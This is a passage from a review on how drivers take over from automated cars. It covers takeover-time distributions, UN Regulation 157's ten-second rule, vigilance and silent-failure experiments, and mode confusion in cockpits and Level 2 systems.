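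Older drivers are not consistently slower to take over. One experiment listed by Liang and colleagues found almost no difference between young and old drivers, and another found a gap of 0.7 seconds when drivers had been reading and the request was not urgent. Six comparisons collected by Zhang and colleagues, several between people aged about 20 and about 70, showed no consistent effect. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by getting less absorbed in the secondary task. Few studies have included anyone over 80.

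The extra 1.19 seconds in the table comes from drivers who had their eyes closed but were not necessarily asleep. A driver in deep sleep may not respond at all, and the table cannot show this because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues note that the published means exclude such drivers, so the means are too low.

### Why averages mislead

A car maker that allowed 2.72 seconds for a takeover would give a large share of drivers too little time. Whether double or triple that figure would be enough depends on how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times cluster at the short end and trail off towards the long end, as in a lognormal distribution, where the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

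If the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.5, the mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the published average. The last column of the table uses the same median but a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted (spread 0.5) | Drivers who have not yet acted (spread 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 16% |
| 7 s | 2% | 7% |
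| 10 s | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The wider spread raises the mean by only 0.4 seconds, which a small experiment might not detect, but it makes drivers who need more than ten seconds over eight times as common. Their share rises to 0.3%, so nearly 3,000 of every million requests would go to such drivers. Many of the experiments have about 20 participants, and a group of that size has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

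The true tail may be heavier than the first of these curves. If the response times of Eriksson and Stanton's undistracted drivers followed a lognormal distribution with their median of 4.57 seconds and a spread of 0.5, a response as slow as 25.75 seconds would occur about once in 3,700 requests. Eriksson and Stanton recorded one in roughly 300 requests. This is a single response from a task without urgency, so it proves little about emergencies.

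Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a high mean takeover time also tend to have a high standard deviation, so the mean partly reflects how long slow drivers take. But they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that they cannot determine a safe time budget from their data. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton as saying that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

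Drivers also need time to respond to the hazard after they take over. Liang and colleagues describe one study in which drivers needed at least four seconds between their first input and the hazard to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. With a seven-second budget, a driver must therefore make the first input within three seconds, and 36% of drivers in the first illustrative distribution would be too slow. A ten-second budget would reduce that to 4%.

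### The ten-second rule

Regulators have settled on ten seconds of warning, with conditions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the original version as mainly a traffic-jam assistant, limited to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

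The regulation sets these rules for a takeover request:

1. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.
2. The system keeps driving and may slow down. It must step up the alert within four seconds.
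3. If the driver has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means braking gently to a stop with the hazard lights on. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
4. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve at once, whatever stage the request has reached.

Before ending a takeover request, the system must confirm that the driver is both holding the wheel and attentive, for example by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. However, gaze tracking doesn't show whether the driver has understood the traffic.

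The car also has to check throughout the journey that somebody is available to respond. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within every 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. If a system used the full time allowed, it could drive for 55 seconds between the driver's last sign of being awake and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre, covering almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. That is acceptable only if the automation can handle whatever it encounters during that time.

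A ten-second warning also requires long-range sensing. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so it must recognise an obstacle from 361 metres away to give the driver ten seconds before reaching it. If the car held its speed for those ten seconds and then braked gently, at the 4 metres per second squared that the regulation aims not to exceed, it would need another 163 metres to stop, or 524 in all.

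Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors can recognise the obstacle only from 200 metres. The driver then has 5.5 seconds before the car reaches it at 130 km/h, and at least ten seconds only at 72 km/h or below. Stopping from 130 km/h takes 130 metres at 5 metres per second squared, the rate above which braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation. To stop in time at that rate, the car must start braking within 1.9 seconds of detecting the obstacle, before the median driver in the illustrative distribution has touched the controls.

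Automatic braking therefore has to protect against sudden obstacles, much as Bainbridge advised for failures that unfold within seconds. The ten-second request is better suited to limits that a map or traffic service can identify in advance, such as the end of the road section where the car can drive itself. The regulation is consistent with this, since it ties the car's maximum operating speed to the capability of its sensors and does not guarantee a minimum warning before an unplanned event.

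A further supplement to Regulation 157 went forward for a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News reported that month that a broader rule for automated driving systems had been adopted, but governments have six months from a formal notice dated 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). After that, the draft, numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties have disagreed, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

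Guidance on the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lets some systems hand control to a "fallback user" when, for example, a police officer gives the car instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the new rule relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A manufacturer that counts on a driver will presumably have to justify its assumptions about slow responders in the safety case, and averages from simulators would be weak evidence.

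### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed budget gives the same time to an alert driver on an empty road and to one holding a tablet in heavy traffic. Liang and colleagues propose to vary it:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time allowed for the manoeuvre after the driver begins to act. To predict the takeover time, the car could use its data on the traffic, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. Liang and colleagues regard heart-rate monitors and similar devices as less dependable because movement disturbs their readings. They calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, from the time budgets recommended in earlier studies. With that buffer, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds would get 8 seconds in total, and one with a predicted time of 4 seconds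 would get 10.

In a 2025 experiment, they tried to find the best buffer. Fifty-seven drivers each did nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks. The drivers drove most safely and felt most comfortable when the buffer was about 5 to 6 seconds. But every request came seven seconds before the obstacle, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver acted within one or two. People who respond that quickly may also be better or more attentive drivers, and the design cannot separate the effect of skill or attention from the benefit of having more time.

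Adaptive time budgets would also help mainly with planned events, because a car can give a slow driver more time only if it detects the problem earlier, and predicting the driver's response does not extend the range of its sensors. Regulation 157 already requires the car to issue a request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, so it could not warn a slow driver any sooner. For unplanned events, a car that predicted a slow response could instead reduce its speed, or stop showing films on its screen when the road ahead looked difficult.

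Predictions of takeover time also miss the drivers who matter most, those who take far longer than anything about them would suggest. If the predicted time is 2.5 seconds and the driver takes 12, an average-sized buffer is too short.

Liang and colleagues argue that results improve as the time budget grows, then level off and eventually decline. They base this curve on scattered findings and have not measured it. In one study they cite, drivers given nine seconds gave more attention to the secondary task than drivers given seven. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Researchers who compared budgets from 3 to 60 seconds judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover.

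However, elderly drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. Liang and colleagues also expect much of the decline to be in comfort and efficiency, and they think safety stays high. A long warning before a motorway exit probably does little harm, as long as the car repeats the request as the exit approaches and can stop by itself.

### Volunteers who expect the request

Nearly everyone in these experiments knows that a takeover is coming. The experimenters explain the alert beforehand, often let people practise responding to it, and then use it repeatedly. Liang and colleagues' drivers got each request 30 to 60 seconds after the automation came on. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of driving in fog, 30 people went through 18 scenarios each. Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers heard a voice prompt about every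 40 seconds. Of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition.

Giving each volunteer several takeover requests yields many measurements from few people. But people respond about a second faster to the second request than to the first, one of the larger effects in the collection. If the illustrative median of 2.5 seconds describes practised drivers and the median for a first request is 3.5 seconds, the share who need more than seven seconds rises from 2% among practised drivers to 8% on a first request. The share who need more than ten seconds rises from 0.3% to 1.8%.

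Simulated cars also reliably warn the driver in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. When the cars drifted out of their lane, the alert came only about half a second beforehand. That is less than the shortest mean takeover time Zhang and colleagues found, so the alert would help a driver little more than no warning at all.

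Gold and colleagues avoided repetition by staging only one crash per person, but even their volunteers had learned the alert sound the same day and waited only about a quarter of an hour to hear it again. Road tests at four manufacturers reported mean takeover times of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but the people at the wheel were there to supervise the car, so these times don't show how quickly an owner who isn't supervising would respond. An owner may go months without an urgent request and then get one halfway through a film. No laboratory can keep a volunteer in a simulator that long, so these experiments have not measured the takeover time that matters most for *r*.

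## Experiments in which the driver is not warned

To measure *w*, the share of silent errors that a watching person catches, experimenters have to stage a failure without announcing it. There is no takeover request, so they time the driver's response from the moment the automation fails. Volunteers caught every failure in some of these experiments, but in others more than a quarter of drivers hit an object straight ahead of them. The difference seems partly due to what the volunteers expected the car to do.

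### Rare signals in the laboratory

The laboratory record starts with Mackworth's clock test of 1948. The clock hand made about 12 double jumps every half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, which works out at one in every 150 movements. The decline in performance that made the test famous was fairly modest, at about 10% after the first 30 minutes, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth found that people recovered fully after a half-hour break.

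Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, who only had a clock to watch. In a simulated flight, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults on the instruments, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures, which the researchers called complacency.

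The effect disappeared when the volunteers had nothing to do but monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. A driver supervising a car is closer to this situation, at least when not using a phone.

Even the steady system in that experiment failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Researchers cite their work as evidence of a "first-failure effect", in which people who have seen only faultless automation respond very poorly the first time it fails.

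In a vigilance task, it is hard to separate the effect of long watching from the effect of rare signals. Visual search experiments isolate rarity better. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later tested this on experts who read mammograms. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the experts missed 30% of cancers at the low rate normal in a clinic, but only 12% when cancer was common. The cancers were the same in both conditions, so the difference cannot be explained by some being harder to see.

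Targets can be far rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

When targets are rare, false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, interprets this as people demanding stronger evidence and giving up the search sooner, much as signal detection theory predicts. But some misses may come from haste. People who are allowed to correct their previous answer can catch their own mistakes, so they had probably seen the target and pressed the wrong key out of habit. On the road,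 a driver has a second or two at most to correct such a mistake.

### Watching for hazards over a long drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) adapted the vigilance task to a driving simulator in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Volunteers rode in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and stressful.

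The same researchers then repeated the drive with 60 licensed drivers, mostly young students. The car followed a straight road in fog at 60 mph and passed a vehicle waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the driver had to press a button on seeing one. Each person met 32 or 64 of these hazards in 40 minutes. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that detection fell by as much as 21%, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers missed more hazards when vehicles appeared more often, or when they could not predict which side of the road a vehicle would appear on.

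The researchers attribute the decline to overload. But false alarms also fell over the drive, which suggests that drivers were becoming more reluctant to press the button as well. In the practice drive one vehicle in ten was dangerous, nearly twice the rate in the main drive, so part of the early decline may be drivers learning that hazards were rarer than they had thought. The experiment is also weak evidence about boredom, since drivers had 15 vehicles a minute to inspect even in the slower version. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) is about monotonous motorways, where the driver has very little to do.

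The miss rates can't be applied to real driving, because each parked vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second, whereas a real hazard stays in view and looks larger as it gets closer. The downward trend has better support. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises an experiment in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, both by hand and with Level 2 automation. Their vigilance declined more with the automation on, by an amount that varied considerably from car to car.

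### Silent steering failures

Experiments in which drivers only press a button also don't measure how they recover control. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, had 30 drivers take back the steering of a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Six times in each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched off, turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees and changed a symbol on the dashboard. The drivers had no other cue. In both drives they read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept them looking up, and in one they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

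The drivers caught all 360 failures. On average they took about 1.5 seconds without the arrows and 2.2 seconds with them, assuming that the paper, which gives these figures the other way round, swapped them by mistake. But in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the centre of the car crossed into another lane. If that counts as catching the failure too late, *w* was 86% in this experiment, not 100%. Of the 50 excursions, 35 happened in the drive with the arrows and the other 15 when drivers were looking mostly at the road.

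Response time did not predict safety well here. Drivers responded sooner on curves (1.5 seconds) than on straights (2.4 seconds), because a car that stops following a curve is easy to notice. Yet 32 of the 50 excursions happened on curves, where the car leaves its lane sooner and needs more steering to bring it back.

These drivers knew from the written instructions that the automation would fail. They also got quicker with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first failure of a given kind to 1.6 seconds at the third.

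In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) did not try to surprise drivers, because they wanted to collect many responses. Twenty people each did 192 trials of 15 seconds, travelling round a bend at 18 mph in a simulator that did not move. In every trial the automation began to steer wrongly. If nobody intervened, some errors would have taken the car off the road in about two seconds, while others were so slight that the trial would have ended first. In half the trials the volunteers also listened for particular letters in a stream of speech. The car left the road only nine times, in 0.25% of trials.

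From these responses the researchers estimated how much time a driver has in hand when taking over. Without the listening task, the average was:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

Both times are in seconds, and the time available is how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody intervened. Suppose the automation stops turning the car on a typical motorway bend at 70 mph, and the car would leave its lane after 2.7 seconds. The average driver would respond after 1.4 seconds, with 1.3 seconds left. If the car drifted so slowly that it took 9 seconds to leave the lane, the driver would respond after 5.4 seconds, with 3.6 seconds left. Drivers respond later to gentle failures but are still safer because they have more time left.

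Mole and colleagues assume that a driver who takes over with less than half a second left is too late to stay in the lane. Their model predicts that 1.3% of failures with two seconds available end outside the lane, or 4.4% when the driver is also listening for letters. They call these figures a best case. When they add a second to the response time to allow for surprise, the average driver has 0.3 seconds left on the motorway bend, which is too little. The model then predicts that more than 75% of failures end outside the lane, both there and on a typical rural bend.

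That extra second comes from experiments in which drivers received an alert, and nobody knows whether it is the right allowance for a failure that comes without one. It is a plausible delay, though, and with it most people would miss a failure that practised volunteers nearly always catch.

Choosing quick drivers would not solve the problem, because a driver who usually responds quickly will sometimes be slow. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the variation in the time left to the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and only 35% to differences between people.

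### Drivers who looked and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which drivers of a real car faced an unexpected collision threat they had not practised for. The 106 volunteers were Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automation. Each sat at the wheel for half an hour while the automated car followed another vehicle almost faultlessly at about 70 km/h. Then the vehicle ahead swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could have glimpsed the object on a curve 14 seconds before reaching it, but the vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact. To avoid a collision at the braking rate used earlier, 7 metres per second squared, they had to brake within about 1.6 seconds of the swerve, though they could start steering a little later.

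In the first of three experiments, the car braked for the object by itself. The 30 drivers had general instructions to supervise and got no reminders. Only one began steering before the automatic brakes came on, two seconds from impact, and another was asleep. Over the half-hour, 11 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds.

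The car did not brake in the other two experiments, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 39%) hit the object. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the bag, so judging the bag harmless does not fully explain the crashes.

Most of the drivers who crashed were watching the road throughout the last five seconds. This was true of all five who crashed in the second experiment and 10 of the 16 who crashed in the third. Distraction still played some part. In the third experiment, the other 6 drivers who crashed glanced away during those seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the object.

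Many of them had been waiting for the car to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 said they had realized too late that they needed to intervene. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

This evidence has weaknesses. Drivers gave the ratings afterwards, when those who had just hit a bag had a motive to say that the car had seemed trustworthy. A few said that a collision on a test track would probably have been harmless, and two of the five in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. No group drove by hand, so it is unknown how many people would have hit the object without automation.

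An older experiment nevertheless supports the idea that seeing the hazard isn't the main difficulty. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), volunteers looked away for various lengths of time, then viewed a road scene and pressed a button if it contained a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how fast they detected imminent hazards. These volunteers only had to recognise danger, whereas Victor and colleagues' drivers also had to decide whether the car would deal with it, and some had no time left to act once it was clear that the car would not.

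*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a similar case on a real road. In December 2022, a car with Level 2 automation gave no warning before hitting a construction vehicle on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. Cones and signs marked the site, and nothing blocked the view.

### Reminders, hands on the wheel and training

Victor and colleagues had designed their second and third experiments to test remedies, so the 28% who crashed did so in spite of them.

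*Attention reminders.* In the second experiment, a driver who looked away for 3.4 seconds got a message on the dashboard. After seven seconds, the message turned red and the car slowed gently. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with over a third of drivers in the first experiment. Across the two experiments with reminders, drivers kept their eyes on the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, compared with 76% without reminders.

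Reminders therefore improve where drivers look. Whether they prevent crashes is unknown, because every group that faced an object in a car that would not brake had received reminders. The crash rate without reminders might well have been higher than 28%, since only one of the 30 drivers in the first experiment steered before the brakes came on.

The reminders also had an advantage over those in ordinary cars, because in the second experiment a person in the back seat triggered them while watching video of the driver's face. Software may be worse at detecting distraction. *Preface to the Special Issue* summarises a test of four algorithms, which were right about half the time when drivers were not distracted. One was right only 30% of the time when drivers were highly distracted.

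*Hands on the wheel.* In the third experiment, all 60 drivers got attention reminders, and half also got a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for five seconds. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got only attention reminders. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel shortly before they crashed. The extra reminders changed drivers' posture, but there was no sign that they improved drivers' responses. The groups were small, so the data are compatible with anything from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower to one 29 points higher.

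*Classroom training.* Before the third experiment, drivers took a half-hour course, usually between a day and two weeks ahead. The course told them that the car would not detect objects on the road, described that exact situation, and explained what to do. Sixteen of the 60 drivers (27%) crashed, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) in the second experiment, where drivers had only read a two-page manual. The samples are small, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not solve the problem. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have persuaded some drivers that the car could do more than the course had said.

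*Experience of failures.* Practice improves drivers' responses, at least when the same failure is repeated. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, drivers responded about 0.6 seconds faster to the third failure than to the first, partly because they had begun to anticipate it. According to the National Academies, people who encounter frequent signals at first detect more of them later, even after signals become rare. This supports simulator training with many failures.

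Experiencing one failure may not prepare drivers for another. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. These drivers had either learned nothing about objects from the drift or regained their trust in the car by then.

Recent search experiments point to the first explanation. Researchers inserted extra targets among the images and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer rare targets, but when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had been inserted. If driving is similar, a course would have to include each kind of failure that drivers might meet. A company can stage the failures it knows about, but some silent failures come from faults its engineers have not yet discovered.

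*Giving the task back.* Another approach is to return the task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in the laboratory in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, returning the task either according to a model of the operator or in response to the operator's performance. Both methods improved monitoring. In a car, this might mean steering by hand for a few minutes every so often. Owners who bought the car to avoid steering may not welcome that. Some researchers would instead have the person drive and the automation step in only when a camera detects that the driver is distracted.

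Only two of these remedies, practice on failures and handing the task back to people, have improved how people respond. The evidence for handing the task back comes from simulated systems monitoring, not from cars.

### One surprise per driver

The driving experiments differ greatly in how often they made the automation fail. In the table, hazards that drivers had to spot count as failures because the automation could not detect them.

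| Experiment | People | Failures per person | Failures per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at junctions, 2019 | 60 | 32 or 64 | 48 or 96 | Detection fell by up to 21% |
| Steering errors on a bend, Mole and colleagues | 20 | 192 | 240 | 0.25% left the road |
| Automation switching off, Louw and colleagues | 30 | 12 | 30 | All noticed; 14% left the lane |
| Drift, then object, Victor and colleagues | 16 | 2 | 4 | 38% ignored the drift; 31% hit the object |
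| Object only, Victor and colleagues | 60 | 1 | 2 | 27% hit the object |

Among the experiments in which drivers had to take control, those with fewer failures had worse results. This fits the theory that rarity makes failures harder to catch but doesn't prove it, because the tasks also differed. An object that appears three seconds ahead is harder to deal with than a gentle drift, however often either occurs.

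An experiment that stages one failure per person measures the share of people who miss a first failure of that kind after that much driving. It cannot show whether the same people would miss the next one, or whether someone who crashed when the failure came after 30 minutes would have coped if it had come after five.

The design also requires many volunteers, because each supplies only one result. An experimenter would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that halves the crash rate from 28% to 14%. Victor and colleagues had 30 in each group when they tested the hands-on-wheel rule. They also had to ask every driver to keep the object secret from colleagues who had not yet taken part.

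Even one failure in half an hour is 20,000 times the earlier illustrative rate of one every 10,000 hours. Volunteers may not know the rate in advance, but unlike an owner on the way to work, they know they are in an experiment on automated driving and so have reason to suspect that something will happen before it ends.

Other features of the track tests also kept drivers more alert than they would have been alone. Two test leaders rode in the car, and one asked the driver about every six minutes how sleepy they felt. The instructions banned phones in the first experiment, and the reminders discouraged looking away in the others. But one of the test leaders was a backup safety driver and the objects were soft, so some volunteers who would have grabbed the wheel to avoid a lorry may have felt safe enough not to.

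## Mode confusion in experiments, surveys and accident reports

The drivers who hit an object on the test track knew that the automation was on and that they were supposed to supervise it. Drivers on the road don't always know this. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is responsible for driving. It lowers *w*, the share of silent errors that a watching person catches, because the driver may have stopped watching or may be waiting for a system that has switched off to act.

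Mode confusion covers three mistakes. In a state error, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, so nobody steers into the next bend. In a capability error, the driver believes the automation can handle something it cannot, such as a stopped lorry. In a responsibility error, the driver believes someone or something else, usually the car, is responsible for watching the road.

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, describes how one mistake can lead to another. In its example, a car slows down on a hill, and the driver thinks the cruise control has reacted to traffic ahead when it is not engaged. The driver might then trust it in the next traffic jam.

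### The cockpit studies

Psychologists first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the same action has different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that airline cockpits had made the problem worse. Early devices changed mode only when the user told them to. An airliner's flight management system can also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a programmed altitude, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

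Their worked example is the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore, India. A pilot could start the aircraft's OPEN DESCENT mode by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob, but within 200 feet of the previous target altitude, selecting a lower altitude was enough. The pilot did this, apparently without realising how close the aircraft was to its target. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained the chosen speed by descending steeply, regardless of the altitude limits in its program. Since the pilot had no reason to expect a new mode, he probably didn't check the display that showed it. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

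Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they failed to disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. A few pilots could describe the settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

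### Three levels in one car

Car drivers now face a similar problem. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. They could drive by hand, use Level 2 or, on some stretches, use Level 3, which was simulated by a driver hidden in the back seat. Level 2 required hands on the wheel and Level 3 did not, and the test leader explained both systems beforehand.

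| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2, or tested doing so | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the clearest case of a state error. Two of these drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but the car had handed over all the driving. All three cases came at the driver's first takeover request, so drivers may quickly learn not to make this mistake. With only 16 drivers, the true share of people who would make it could be from about 4% to 46%.

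Drivers who took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 may have mistaken it for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions or been testing the car. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered beside the wheel. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is harmless, though one driver who did so was still trying to work out how the two systems differed.

Earlier studies summarised by Kim and colleagues suggest that the number of automation levels in a car affects how often drivers make mode errors. In a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, drivers made more of these errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. But responsibility errors can occur even with a single level. In interviews after another road trial, people whose Level 2 car had performed well concluded that they were not responsible for the driving.

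A missed failure does not by itself prove that the driver was confused. In the test-track study *From Driver to Supervisor* (2023), six people did not notice a Level 2 car drifting out of its lane, although the researchers had told them to supervise it constantly. They may have known their role and still missed the drift.

### A driver who thought his Tesla was steering

Wilson and colleagues recorded several state errors on public roads in a 2020 study of the Tesla Model S, whose Level 2 system is called Autopilot. Van der Ploeg and colleagues quote one of the drivers, a 51-year-old man who had his foot off the accelerator and his hands on the wheel and believed that Autopilot was steering. He noticed that he was having to turn the wheel himself to follow the lane, and only then saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard.

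The display was correct, but he discovered that the steering assistance was off by feeling it in the wheel. His foot was off the accelerator and the cruise control was probably still holding the car's speed, which would have made it easy to believe the whole system was on. If he had let go of the wheel, his first clue might have been the car leaving its lane.

None of the mode confusion in this study or two similar ones led to a hazard. But the researchers riding in Wilson and colleagues' car often had to point out the mistake, so nobody knows how long the drivers would have stayed confused without help.

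### When the car drops one function and keeps another

A Level 2 system combines lane centring, which steers, with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring usually depends on a camera that finds the lane markings. If worn paint or heavy rain hides them, the car may stop steering while the cruise control carries on. The Level 2 system in Kim and colleagues' road study worked this way. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, therefore argue that a car's fixed SAE level matters less for everyday safety than the level operating at a given moment.

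The driver may have little time to notice the change. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 100 km/h, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide with 0.8 metres to spare on each side, when the automation stops steering. On a straight road, if the car is pointing half a degree to one side, it reaches the lane marking after 3.3 seconds. If it goes straight on at the start of a curve with a radius of one kilometre, it reaches the marking after 1.4 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but Louw and colleagues' drivers, who knew that the automation would fail, took about 1.5 seconds to respond on curves.

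Drivers may also find it harder to notice when only the automated steering switches off than when the whole system does. According to Kim and colleagues, drivers in the 2020 Tesla study often realized from the car's speed, rather than from the display, that the automation had switched off. They would not get that clue if cruise control were still working.

Partial deactivation also makes confusion more likely when it does the most harm. Suppose a driver catches half of silent failures when correctly informed and none when confused. If the driver is confused 5% of the time and failures occur at random, *w* falls only from 50% to 47.5%. But if the loss of lane markings causes the confusion in 40% of failures, *w* falls to 30%. The average rate of confusion over a whole journey can therefore greatly understate the problem.

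Sometimes the driver's duties change while the car does the same work. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which has a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system automatically switches to hands-on mode. The dashboard symbol changes, but the first warning to hold the wheel comes only after 15 seconds without steering input, when the car has travelled more than 500 metres at that speed.

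### What owners believe

Some owners do not know which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 1,487 US owners whether their car had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. Both functions were standard on every car in the survey, according to an equipment catalogue. Yet 17.1% of owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

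Every car in the survey had both functions, so owners could be wrong only by saying that their car lacked one. An owner who makes this mistake may be startled when the car steers, but is unlikely to rely on the steering. It is more dangerous to think that a car has a function it lacks, but the survey could not count owners who make that mistake.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla cars with Level 2 systems on whether they thought lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane. It did in the Ford and Nissan systems, but Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car when the driver steered, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an article by IIHS, the US insurers' road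 safety institute. Most owners of all four makes thought their system stayed on. A Tesla owner who believed this might steer round a pothole and then let go of the wheel while nothing was steering the car.

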